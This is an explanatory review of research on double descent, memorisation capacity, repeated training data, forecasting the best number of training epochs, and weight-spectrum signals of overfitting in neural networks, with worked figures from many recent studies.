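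The review *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) describes a second boundary beyond the interpolation threshold. In a simple model where one network learns from another's labels, solutions that fit the data exist once the learner has enough parameters, but researchers conjecture that training algorithms cannot find them efficiently just past that point. With still more parameters, solutions with large margins merge into dense clusters, where they should be easier to find. If large networks behave the same way, counting constraints and parameters would underestimate the network size at which training succeeds, and a developer would still need trial runs to find it.

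## Do language models show double descent?

Developers train most language models on so much text that they use most of it only once. Overtraining requires repeated data, as Advani and Saxe point out, so the harmful fitting of noise that causes double descent has little chance to build up.

Such a model is also far from the interpolation threshold. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much GPT-style transformers can store by training them on random sequences. These contain no patterns to generalise from, so any improvement over guessing shows how many bits a model has memorised. A sequence of 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048 holds 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they were trained on.

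By that measure, Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Even if each token carried only 2 bits that could not be predicted from general knowledge of language, those bits would total 30 trillion, about a thousand times what the model can memorise.

### Is the effect irrelevant in practice?

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that double descent, like grokking, is mostly an edge case. Scaling studies, which measure loss over a wide range of model sizes, generally show no peak in language models or vision transformers, possibly because ordinary training includes regularisation. The paper recommends using such effects to test general theories instead of explaining each one separately. It includes a mock theory in which the number of primes among a network's rounded weights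 tracks test error through both double descent and grokking, but the theory doesn't help predict anything else.

The paper answers three objections but doesn't dispute that double descent is rare in practice. Linear models show it too, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) stresses, so language models should show it whenever model size and data meet the right conditions. A smooth curve in a scaling study is weak evidence against this, because models trained on each text about once never come near the threshold where double descent occurs.

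Morris and colleagues did reach the threshold, by training small transformers on samples of web text of different sizes. Test loss rose as the information in the text approached the model's capacity, and fell rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. A developer who knows how many bits the model can store per parameter and can estimate the bits in the text could forecast this peak before training. But their runs lasted a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, or about 20,000 passes over a sample of 100,000 sequences, which is far more than anyone uses to pretrain a language model.

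With fewer passes over the data, Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, found a rise in test loss but no clear second descent. They trained 12-layer transformers of many widths on 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare for up to 50 epochs. After about 21 epochs, test loss began to rise with width, peaking at a width of around 400 and staying high in much larger models. The peak disappeared with early stopping.

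This rise may be ordinary overfitting. A 12-layer transformer of width 400 with the usual proportions has about 23 million weights, excluding its vocabulary embeddings. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, these could store more than 80 million bits, while the training text contains fewer than 5 million. The models were therefore well past the threshold and needed only enough epochs to memorise the text. The experiments also differ in that Morris and colleagues varied the amount of data, while Fraij and Dauncey varied the size of the model.

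### Repeating a small part of the text

Developers remove duplicates from web text, but some copies remain, and developers sometimes repeat their best sources on purpose. A model can then train on most of its text once and on a small part hundreds of times.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues were the first to study the effects of repeated data systematically, in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, usually drawing 10% of them from a small repeated pool. An 800-million-parameter model trained on 0.1% of the data 100 times did almost as badly on new text as a 340-million-parameter model. Repeating the data far fewer or far more times did less harm.

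They explained the damage with rough numbers. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half that size about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth perfectly but predicts everything else like the smaller one, its average training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly better than 2.0, so training favours the exchange even though the model gets worse at predicting new text. A large pool repeated a few times is too hard to memorise, and a tiny pool takes up little of the model's capacity, so the damage should peak at a pool size in between.

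Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training lengths closer to current practice. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on filtered and deduplicated web text. The standard length was 20 tokens per parameter, and they also tried between a quarter and four times that length on most sizes. Repeated documents always supplied 10% of the tokens. If N is the number of parameters, a run of standard length contains 2N repeated tokens, so with R repeats

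pool of distinct repeated tokens = 2N / R

A higher repeat count therefore means a smaller pool, while the compute stays the same. In all 25 combinations of model size and training length, the loss on held-out text was highest at an intermediate repeat count. This peak loss was 1.0 to 4.2% higher than the loss without repeats, with a median of 3.1%. The peaks were broad, and in some sweeps the loss fell only slightly at high repeat counts.

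These percentages look small, but loss falls slowly with compute, so a small increase is expensive to make up. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to six runs without repeats:

loss = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. For the 344-million-parameter model, the curve gives a loss of about 2.93 without repeats. At the worst repeat count the loss was about 3.01, which a run without repeats would reach with 67% of the compute. A third of the compute was wasted, although only a tenth went on repeated text. The curve has three fitted constants and only six data points, so the size of the waste is less certain than the existence of the peak.

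### The worst number of repeats

The location of the peak followed a power law:

worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

| Parameters N | Worst repeat count (law) | Compute wasted at the worst count |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 1,360 | 19% |
| 93 million | 520 | 21% |
| 153 million | 320 | 26% |
| 344 million | 150 | 33% |
| 1 billion | 53 (extrapolated) | not measured |
| 7 billion | 8 (extrapolated) | not measured |

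This forecast can be made in advance, since it needs only the size of the model. A developer could use it to decide which sources to deduplicate more carefully or how often to repeat a favoured one. However, a model with 7 billion parameters is 20 times the size of the largest one Chudnovsky and colleagues tested. At about 62 billion parameters, the law gives a single repeat, which means no repetition, so it must fail before that size. They say it is not an exact predictive tool for very large models. They also used only one architecture, one text collection and one share of repeated tokens, and trained each configuration once.

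They write that the most damaging amount of repeated data grows faster than compute, but their own fit makes it proportional to C^0.93, which is slightly slower. With 100 times the compute, that amount becomes about 72 times as large, while the total number of training tokens becomes only 10 times as large because the rest of the compute goes into a bigger model. The most damaging number of repeats falls as models grow because the amount of repeated data grows faster than the total number of tokens.

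The exponent also depends on what counts as a parameter. Chudnovsky and colleagues include the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back, which make up 85% of the smallest model and half of the largest. Without them, the largest model is 34 times the size of the smallest instead of 10 times, and the peaks of those two models give an exponent of about −0.62. A 7-billion-parameter model would then do worst at about 15 repeats instead of 8. Hernandez and colleagues fitted exponents of −0.50 and −0.56 to the two edges of the harmful range. (Their table prints these as 50 and 56, but only the negative fractions agree with the predictions in their text.)

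The cause of the damage is not as clear as the pattern. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the harm peaks when memorising the repeated pool takes up much of the model's capacity. At the worst repeat count, the 344-million-parameter model's pool was about 4.5 million tokens, or roughly 19 million bits at the model's usual loss. At the 3.6 bits per weight measured by Morris and colleagues, the model's weights outside the embeddings could store about 610 million bits, so the pool would fill only 3% of that capacity. For the smallest model the figure is about 2%. But Morris and colleagues measured capacity after far longer training, and a model in an ordinary run may store text less efficiently.

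None of these peaks is a moment in a training run. As on a model-size curve, each point is a separate model, and Chudnovsky and colleagues evaluated only the final checkpoint of each. A developer whose data contain the worst number of repeats cannot escape the damage by waiting for it to pass, and an ordinary-looking loss curve may hide it. Hernandez and colleagues did see test loss fall, rise and fall again within single runs, but only when repeats made up 90% of the tokens. At 50%, the bump became a long plateau. (How many times to repeat a whole collection of text is a separate question, and the next section takes it up.)

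### Duplicates in linear regression

To find out whether the peak requires a language model, Chudnovsky and colleagues looked for it in linear regression. The labels are an exact weighted sum of many features, but the model sees only m of them, and the effect of the others looks like noise. The training data contain n examples that appear once and d examples that appear r times each. If C₁ and C₂ are the matrices XᵀX for the two groups, with every example counted once, the expected test error is

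1 + trace[ (C₁ + rC₂)⁻¹ (C₁ + r²C₂) (C₁ + rC₂)⁻¹ ]

in units of the variance of the unseen part of the labels. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues. The harm comes from the r² in the middle. In r fresh examples the noise would partly cancel, and the middle term would grow only as r. Copies all carry the same noise, so it adds up.

Random matrix theory gives the average of this formula for large problems. With 10,000 training examples in total, of which copies make up 1,000, and with 1,000 visible features, it gives these values:

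| Repeats r | Distinct repeated examples d | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 333 | 1.129 |
| 13 | 77 | 1.148 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.133 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.126 |

The error is highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where dozens of examples each have enough weight to distort the model. With few repeats, no example has much extra weight. With very many repeats, the model fits the noise in the repeated examples almost exactly, but a single example can distort only one of the 1,000 directions. The error then approaches 1.125, the value for a model trained on the other 9,000 examples alone.

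Doubling the number of visible features in the regression moves the peak to about 10 repeats of 100 examples. Larger language models likewise did worst with fewer repeats of a larger pool. But if training is lengthened by doubling the amount of data, with copies still making up a tenth of it, the worst pool size in the regression stays at around 80 examples and the worst repeat count nearly doubles, to about 25. In the language models, longer training hardly changed the worst repeat count, so the worst pool size grew. The regression explains why a peak can exist, but a developer could not use it to forecast how the peak moves in a longer run.

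### Fine-tuning on a small set of examples

In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples, so examples are often repeated. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on long worked solutions written by other models. They trained for 51,200 steps each time, with one example per step, and varied the number of different examples. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

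| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 37% | 33% | 29% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 39% | 36% | 23% |
| 128 | 400 | 38% | 30% | 12% |

Training Olmo 3 7B, an open model, for 128 passes over 400 examples beat training it for one pass over 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points, depending on the test. By the standard measures, the model trained on repeated examples was badly overfitted. Its training loss had approached zero, its loss on held-out solutions had risen substantially, and it had become more confident in predictions that did not match those solutions. Early stopping on held-out loss would have discarded the better models. Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, so the comparison did not favour repetition.

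Much of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit. After one epoch, Olmo 3 7B finished only 31% of its GPQA answers, and unfinished answers count as wrong. After 16 epochs over 3,200 examples, it finished 99%. Accuracy among the finished answers was 43% after one epoch, 46% after four and 41% after 16, so there is little sign that the model became better at science. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that the model learned the form of a solution more than its content.

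Kopiczko and colleagues propose stopping when the model predicts nearly every training token correctly, since accuracy levels off at around that point. This rule detects the plateau rather than forecasting it, because the signal arrives at about the same time. The signal would also come too late for Qwen3 4B. Its accuracy was highest at 8 epochs, when it predicted 96% of the training tokens correctly, and had fallen several points by the time it predicted 100%.

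### Is test loss a good guide to behaviour?

Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts the exact words of someone else's solution, so it can rise even as the model becomes more likely to reach an answer of its own. But loss and accuracy can also worsen together. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) continued the pretraining of language models on a mixture of general text and 100 million tokens of mathematics, repeated up to 180 times. Accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at about 50 repeats, then fell sharply as held-out loss rose. The increase in loss came from the hardest-to-predict tokens, while the loss on easy tokens stayed near zero.

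Test loss can also understate the damage from repeated data. When Hernandez and colleagues repeated 3% of the tokens the most harmful number of times, test loss rose no more than it would have if the model were about 15% smaller. But the model performed as if it were up to three times smaller when copying a passage that had already appeared several times in its input. Its induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, had also deteriorated.

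The theories of double descent forecast loss or error on the task a network trains on. Even with an accurate forecast of these, a developer would not have known that Olmo 3 7B would start finishing its answers, or that Hernandez and colleagues' models would lose much of their ability to copy. The same caution applies to safety-relevant behaviour, which a later section examines.

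## Can the turning point of a repeated-data run be calculated in advance?

A developer with a limited corpus and spare compute can train on the whole corpus several times. Validation loss, the test loss on text set aside for monitoring the run, falls for a number of epochs and then rises as the model overfits. The rise is easy to see when it comes, but developers usually lower the learning rate gradually until a preset last step, so they have to choose the number of epochs before the run starts.

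Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, calculate the turning point for a random-feature model. The model has N trainable weights and learns from the same P examples, with the batches in the same order, every epoch. They use dynamical mean-field theory, which Montanari and Urbani also used for two-layer networks.

### How dynamical mean-field theory works

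The course of training depends on two large random matrices, one holding the training data and the other the random features. Every weight affects every other through these matrices, so nobody can follow the weights one by one in a large model. But because each weight interacts only weakly with many others, their combined effect in a large model is almost the same for every random draw of the matrices. The theory therefore averages over all possible draws and keeps only a few typical quantities: the error on a typical training example, the update to a typical random feature, and the error that remains in each underlying direction of the data.

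Two functions describe how the rest of the system acts on these quantities:

- A correlation function gives the average product of the errors at two different steps. When the two steps are the same, this is the mean squared error, so the test loss comes straight out of the solution.
- A response function gives the change at a later step that results from a small push at an earlier one.

Both functions are averages over the typical quantities, which in turn depend on both functions, so they all have to be calculated together. Because a push cannot affect earlier steps, the calculation can proceed forwards from the start of training.

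During the first epoch every batch is new to the model. Its error on a batch, measured just before the update, is on average the same as its error on test data. In the second epoch the first batch returns. The earlier update moved the weights towards that batch's labels, and some of this change is still there. To a first approximation, in a direction with eigenvalue λ, the fraction that survives an epoch of T updates is

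(1 − ηλ)^(T−1)

where η is the learning rate. With 100 updates per epoch, almost nothing survives if ηλ is 0.1, but 91% survives if it is 0.001. The model's memory of individual examples therefore builds up in the weak directions. In the equations, the data link two steps from different epochs only when both steps use the same batch. These links make the error on a returning batch smaller than the error on new data, and the gap between training and test loss widens as epochs accumulate.

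Simulations of the random-feature model closely matched the predicted loss for different widths and batch sizes. Yang and colleagues also proved that the theory's error shrinks as width and batch size grow, but the proof holds only for a fixed number of steps.

### The crossover and the slow rise

Two exponents, a and b, describe the data. The k-th strongest feature has an eigenvalue proportional to k^(−b), and its contribution to the loss before training is proportional to k^(−a). A large b means a few features account for most of the variation in the data, and a large a means the labels depend mostly on the strongest features. Both exponents must be above 1, and the results below also require a to be less than b + 1.

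Learning the k-th feature takes a time of about k^b. By time τ the model has learned roughly the first τ^(1/b) features, and the others leave a loss of order τ^(−(a−1)/b). But P examples can determine only about P features, so this progress ends at a crossover time of order P^b. What happens next depends on the number of weights. At the interpolation threshold, N = P, the test loss gains a term

growing loss ≈ P^(−(a−1+b/2)) × √τ

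If N and P differ by a fixed ratio, the growth eventually stops.

For example, take a = b = 2 and 1,000 examples, and set all unknown constants to 1:

| Time τ | Features learned | Loss from unlearned features | Growing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | not yet present |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | not yet present |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

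The turning point comes at a time of about a million. A run a hundred times longer than this has roughly the same loss as one a hundred times shorter. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theory's scaling laws leave out the constants.

The square-root law depends on assumptions about the late-time solution that Yang and colleagues state but do not prove. It also applies only to labels without noise. Noise of variance σ² adds a second growing term, which is larger than the first once σ² exceeds about P^(−(a−1)), or 0.001 in the example. This threshold falls as datasets grow, so even slight noise eventually causes most of the rise.

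### When should an ensemble stop?

An ensemble is a set of models whose predictions the developer averages. If E models have different random features but train on the same data, the test loss of their average is

loss = shared error + (single-model error − shared error) / E

The shared error is the average product of two models' errors on the same input. It stays bounded, so all of the square-root growth is in the second term, which averaging over E models divides by E. A larger ensemble can therefore train longer before its loss turns upward.

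How much longer depends on a and b. When they are equal, and every feature has the same squared weight in the true rule, the shared error falls towards its limit as 1/τ. Its slope is then proportional to 1/τ², and the slope of the growing term is proportional to 1/(E√τ). Setting the two equal gives

best stopping time ∝ P^b × E^(2/3)

With eight times as many models, each should train four times as long. If a is greater than b, the best training time is proportional to the number of models, E, and if a is less than b, it levels off as E grows. These laws hold for large ensembles.

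The values of a and b also determine how to spend extra compute on a fixed dataset. When a = b, a developer with 100 times the compute should train about 16 times as many models, each for about 6 times as long.

### Did the theory predict the language-model results?

Yang and colleagues also trained transformers on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web text, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. For a model with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, validation loss was lowest after about 14 epochs on 10 million tokens and about 9 epochs on 100 million. On 100 million tokens, the lowest loss came earlier in larger models, moving from epoch 21 to epoch 6 as the models grew from 11 million to 680 million parameters.

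Averaging four of the 85-million-parameter models gave a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than a single model of twice the width, which has as many parameters as the four together. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and a loss 0.16 nats lower means that the probability given to the correct next token is typically about 17% higher. In similar comparisons for six model shapes, averaging lowered the loss by between 0.12 and 0.20 nats.

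The theory did not predict any of these stopping times. Yang and colleagues did not measure a and b for FineWeb and do not know which parameter and token counts correspond to N and P. They describe the later stopping of ensembles as "qualitatively consistent" with the theory, and say that a quantitative link would have to account for feature learning and the optimiser.

Even the trends only partly match the theory. Ensembles did stop later, but the best epoch grew as E^0.27, where E is the number of models, for ensembles of one to four. Four models therefore trained about 1.5 times as long as one, while the E^(2/3) law predicts 2.5 times. An ensemble of four may be too small for that law to apply.

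The part of the loss that averaging removes behaved roughly as the theory suggests. In runs on 20 million tokens, it was nearly constant for the first 1,000 steps, then grew about tenfold by epoch 40 (step 6,100). Square-root growth over the same interval would have been only about 2.5-fold.

The theory predicts the wrong direction for the effect of dataset size. At a fixed batch size and learning rate, the length of an epoch is proportional to the dataset size P, so a crossover at P^b comes after a number of epochs proportional to P^(b−1). The theory therefore predicts that the best number of epochs rises when the model and the dataset grow together, but the fits to the language models, taken together, imply that it falls about threefold when both grow tenfold.

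### Can larger datasets be repeated more?

In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary linear regression with noisy labels. They calculated exactly how large a dataset would have to be for one pass over it to do as well as K passes over n examples, with the best constant learning rate in each case. If K is much smaller than log n, the dataset would have to be K times as large, so repeated data are as good as new. If K is much larger than log n, this ratio levels off at a ceiling proportional to log n. When all features have the same variance, the ceiling is (ln n)/4, or about 3.5 for a million examples and 5.2 for a billion.

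In a second solvable case, some features are much rarer than others, as some words are in text, and the ceiling grows as a power of n. The theory predicted an exponent of 2/7, or about 0.286, and simulations gave 0.279.

In both cases extra epochs eventually stop helping, but the loss never rises. The first result assumes far more examples than features, and in that setting a developer can avoid overfitting by tuning the learning rate for the planned training length. The rising loss in Yang and colleagues' work comes from the opposite situation, a model at its interpolation threshold. Whether a turning point exists therefore depends on the model's size relative to the data, and a forecaster would need to know which of the two theories is closer to the planned run.

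Yan and colleagues tested the trend on a language model with 300 million parameters, using between 200 million and 2 billion unique tokens. They recorded how many epochs it took for the repeated data to be worth only 75% of the same amount of fresh data. It took about 5.2 epochs for a billion tokens, and this number rose with the logarithm of the dataset size. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that more unique data delays overfitting.

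Yang and colleagues found the reverse in their runs, where the turning point moved from 14 epochs to 9 as the corpus grew. Their corpora were very small for the model, at 0.1 to 1.2 tokens per parameter, which may explain the difference. Yan and colleagues also measured when repetition starts to lose value, which happens before the turning point and need not move with it.

### Curves fitted to small runs

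Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to small runs, that forecast the loss of larger ones. The usual form for fresh data is

loss = floor + A/N^α + B/D^β

for N parameters and D tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues extended it to repeated data in 2023 by replacing D with a smaller, effective amount. For U unique tokens and R epochs, it is

effective data = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/15.4))]

Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh data, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.4 epochs of fresh data. The effective amount always rises with R, so this law cannot produce a turning point. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the law.

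Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeated tokens as fresh and add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of the penalty is c(R − 1)N/U, with one fitted constant c. The loss is then lowest at

R = [βB × U^(1−β) / (cN)]^(1/(1+β))

This formula gives the turning point before the run starts. The turning point comes later with more unique data and earlier with a larger model. Weight decay at ten times the usual amount reduced the penalty by about 70%. If β is 0.3 and nothing else changes, this reduction moves the turning point to about 2.5 times as many epochs.

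Lovelace and colleagues tested a more flexible version of their law by training models with the parameter and epoch counts it predicted to be best. For 500 million unique tokens and their largest compute budget, these were 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, although they had fitted the law only to runs with at most a billion parameters. Muennighoff's law gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs. The first model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7, and the second 19.3. The new law's choices also performed better in the other two settings they tried.

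### How well does a fitted turning point transfer?

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured turning points directly. They trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens, with a separate run for each number of epochs so that the learning rate always finished its decline. For five sizes between 127 million and 2 billion parameters, the best number of epochs fell from 15.3 to 3.6. They summarise these results as

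best number of epochs ≈ 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51

The other measurements in their paper, and those of Yang and colleagues, make it possible to check this formula on runs that played no part in the fit:

| Runs | Unique tokens per parameter | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters (used in the fit) | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 127 million parameters (used in the fit) | 7.9 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| 59 million parameters, same text | 17 | 19 | no clear rise by 64 |
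| Chai and Xiong's second series, web text | 2.5 | 7.2 | 3.7 to 4.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, 100 million tokens | 1.2 | 4.9 | 9 |
| Yang and colleagues, 10 million tokens | 0.12 | 1.5 | 14 |

Within the range of the fit, the formula is off by nearly a factor of two once the model family or training recipe changes, and it is off by much more outside that range. Some of the error for Yang and colleagues' runs may come from their constant learning rate and from reading the minimum off a single run.

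Token and parameter counts also leave out the order of repetition and the type of text, which both matter. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text many times in a row instead of once per epoch, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though all the counts stayed the same. Computer code could be repeated for fewer epochs than web text without harm.

Weight decay can move the turning point more than any of these. Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens and found that their largest models needed about 30 times the standard weight decay. With this tuning, the loss kept falling as models grew, and the fitted curve levels off at 3.43 for an infinitely large model. An ensemble of 300-million-parameter models levels off at 3.34 as more members are added, and three members are enough to beat 3.43. When they tuned the members for a very large ensemble, the limit fell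 to 3.27. The best members trained for more epochs with less weight decay, so each was more overfitted than the best single model. This agrees with the theory of Yang and colleagues, in which larger ensembles usually stop training later.

Ensembles may also make the forecasts more reliable. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) fitted laws for the loss, learning rate and weight decay, then tested them with up to 12 times the compute of the runs used in the fit. The loss of single models drifted above the forecast and eventually rose with more compute, while the loss of ensembles kept falling as forecast. Baron and colleagues suggest that the single-model forecasts failed because they relied on much larger models or many more epochs than the fit had covered. With ensembles, most of the extra compute goes into training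 more models of a size already tested.

### Is an exact theory better than a fitted curve?

For a language model, fitted curves are currently better than exact theories for predicting the turning point. The theories have not yet yielded an epoch count for any real network, while researchers have used fitted laws to choose good settings for runs larger than those used in the fit. The theories are more useful for explaining why the curves transfer badly. In the random-feature model, the rise depends on the ratio of weights to examples, two properties of the data, and label noise, and a formula that uses only U/N omits most of these factors.

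A developer should therefore fit the curve to small runs with the same text, optimiser and schedule as the planned run, and adjust the weight decay for each size. Missing the minimum by a little barely raises the loss because the curve is flat there, but overshooting by a lot raises it considerably for large models. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the models with 1 and 2 billion parameters were worse after 32 epochs than after one, so it is safer to plan too few epochs than too many.

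Developers may be able to use the training loss to see the turning point coming during the run. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, reports that validation loss starts to rise once the training loss falls below a lower bound that applies to unrepeated data. A developer could estimate such a bound from single-pass runs and watch the training loss approach it. If the same rule held for language models, the developer would have an early warning without needing to know the number of epochs in advance.

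## Can the spectrum of the weights warn of trouble during a run?

If overfitting changes a network's weights in a recognisable way, a developer could test any checkpoint for it without test data. So could an outsider who has downloaded an open model and knows nothing about its training. Random matrix theory offers a starting point because it describes what a weight matrix looks like before training.

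### Heavy tails

A layer's weights start out random. If the matrix W has N rows and M columns, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N at first follow the Marchenko-Pastur law and end at a sharp upper edge. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney observed that in trained networks the eigenvalues usually extend well beyond this edge and thin out as a power law:

density(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. Eigenvalues twice as large are 16 times rarer when α = 4, but only four times rarer when α = 2. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) describes such tails in nearly 7,500 weight matrices from pretrained networks, and links smaller exponents to better generalisation in a small image classifier.

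Martin's open-source tool WeightWatcher estimates α for each layer. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) scores a whole network by multiplying each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averaging the results. According to the theory behind the tool, an α below 2 indicates overfitting and a large α indicates that the layer has learned little. Sources disagree on the upper end of the healthy range. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) puts it at 4, and the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) puts it at 6. The developers of Bielik, a language model, ran WeightWatcher on every checkpoint from one stage of its fine-tuning and used the α values to help choose between them.

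Later tests found limits to the use of α. In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026), the exponent of one layer predicted the amount of label noise almost perfectly (R² = 0.984) when only the noise varied, but it failed when the training settings varied too. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) showed in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* that the shape of a matrix biases the estimate of α, so values from a long, thin layer and a square one are not directly comparable. They correct for this by sampling submatrices with the same proportions. Both problems are less serious when following one run than when comparing different models, because the shapes and most of the settings stay fixed during a run.

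### Counting correlation traps

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, randomly shuffle the entries of a layer's weight matrix, which keeps every weight but destroys the arrangement. They then fit the Marchenko-Pastur noise law to the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix. For a layer with 784 inputs and 200 outputs, whose weights have variance σ², the law's upper edge is at 2.27σ². They count the eigenvalues that lie further above the edge than random fluctuations would allow, and call these outliers correlation traps. They repeat the shuffle because the count varies a little each time.

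Prakash and Martin trained three networks for much longer than usual to produce overfitting. Each network memorised its training data, then grokked, and finally lost much of its accuracy on new data while still fitting the training data almost perfectly. They call this late loss of generalisation anti-grokking.

The first network was a three-layer classifier that learned from 1,000 MNIST digits for 10 million steps, or two million passes through the data. It had no weight decay, and its initial weights were eight times the usual size, which encourages grokking. The first layer had no traps while the network was memorising or when its test accuracy peaked, but it had nine at the end, when test accuracy was about 50%. That is well above the 10% expected by chance for ten digits, though an earlier version of the work, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026),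 describes it as a collapse to chance. With a little weight decay, the first layer ended with two traps and accuracy fell much less.

The second network, a one-layer transformer, learned modular addition. Its test accuracy averaged 97% after grokking and 68% in the late phase. None of its eight weight matrices had a trap before the late phase, when each had between three and seven.

The third was an eight-layer transformer similar to GPT-2. It learned artificial facts that link one item to another, and had to combine pairs of these facts to answer new questions. It too lost a substantial part of its accuracy on new questions, and traps appeared around when its test loss began to rise from its minimum.

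### What does a trap measure?

Shuffling a layer's weight matrix keeps only its list of weights, so the outliers in the shuffled matrix must come from the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement. A single weight about 20 times the typical size is enough to create an outlier in a 784 by 200 matrix, according to the formula for the BBP transition in rectangular matrices. Prakash and Martin found extreme weights in all three layers of the digit classifier during the late phase.

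They argue that traps are more than a few large weights. At one late checkpoint, the classifier had 38 traps on average over repeated shuffles. After they set that many of its largest weights to zero, about 23 traps remained. But the classifier may just have more unusually large weights than they set to zero. In another check, they drew weights at random from each layer, allowing repeats, and got almost the same number of traps as from shuffling. This is what one would expect if the count depends only on how large the weights are.

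A simpler statistic might therefore do the same job. Prakash and Martin tried kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur, and found that it tracked overfitting in the GPT-2-style network but not in the addition network. They prefer the noise law also because it gives a threshold, whereas nobody knows what kurtosis value should raise an alarm.

### Is a trap harmful?

An outlier is not always bad for a model. Prakash and Martin illustrate this with a regression result by Li and Sonthalia. Suppose there are four parameters per training example, the inputs have 1 + g times as much variance in one direction as in each of the others, and the labels depend on that direction. The extra variance creates a visible outlier once g exceeds 2. This variance raises the test error when g is below 8 and lowers it when g is above 8. With only two parameters per example, it never raises the error.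 The result is only an analogy for network weights, because it concerns the inputs of a regression.

To test a particular trap, Prakash and Martin remove it from the shuffled matrix and then reverse the shuffle, which gives an edited copy of the original network. They feed random inputs to both networks and compare the probabilities p and q that the two assign to each possible answer. Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

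JSD = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), with m = (p + q)/2

where KL(p, m) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over all answers. The divergence is zero if removing the trap changes nothing, and grows with the size of the change.

Removing traps with a higher divergence also tended to change the test error more. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement in order, was 0.85 for the digit classifier, 0.90 for the addition network and 0.71 for the GPT-2-style network. Random inputs gave nearly the same ranking as real digits. But the divergence cannot distinguish a harmful trap from a useful one, since removing either changes the network's answers. Telling them apart requires measuring test error before and after the removal, which takes labelled data. The data-free part of the method therefore only identifies the traps worth testing.

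Removing traps improved the digit classifier's test accuracy. From a late checkpoint with 50.3% accuracy, 3,000 more epochs of ordinary training gave 50.8%. Training with repeated trap removal gave 64.5%, and training with a matching edit to the largest weights gave 58.9%. The cruder edit therefore produced about 60% of the gain from removing traps.

Prakash and Martin also found many traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI has released. They present this finding as exploratory, because they did not remove the traps or measure their effect on behaviour. Without earlier checkpoints, they also cannot tell whether the traps appeared late in training or were present for most of it. They warn against using trap counts as a general score for overfitting or safety.

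### Do traps come before the fall in accuracy?

The evidence on timing is mixed. Prakash and Martin mostly describe traps as appearing at the onset of the decline and multiplying as accuracy falls. However, they also show a shuffled spectrum from the digit classifier just before the collapse, and it already has one large outlier. Across five checkpoints from each phase, the classifier's three layers together averaged 2.3 traps in the good phase and 34 in the bad one.

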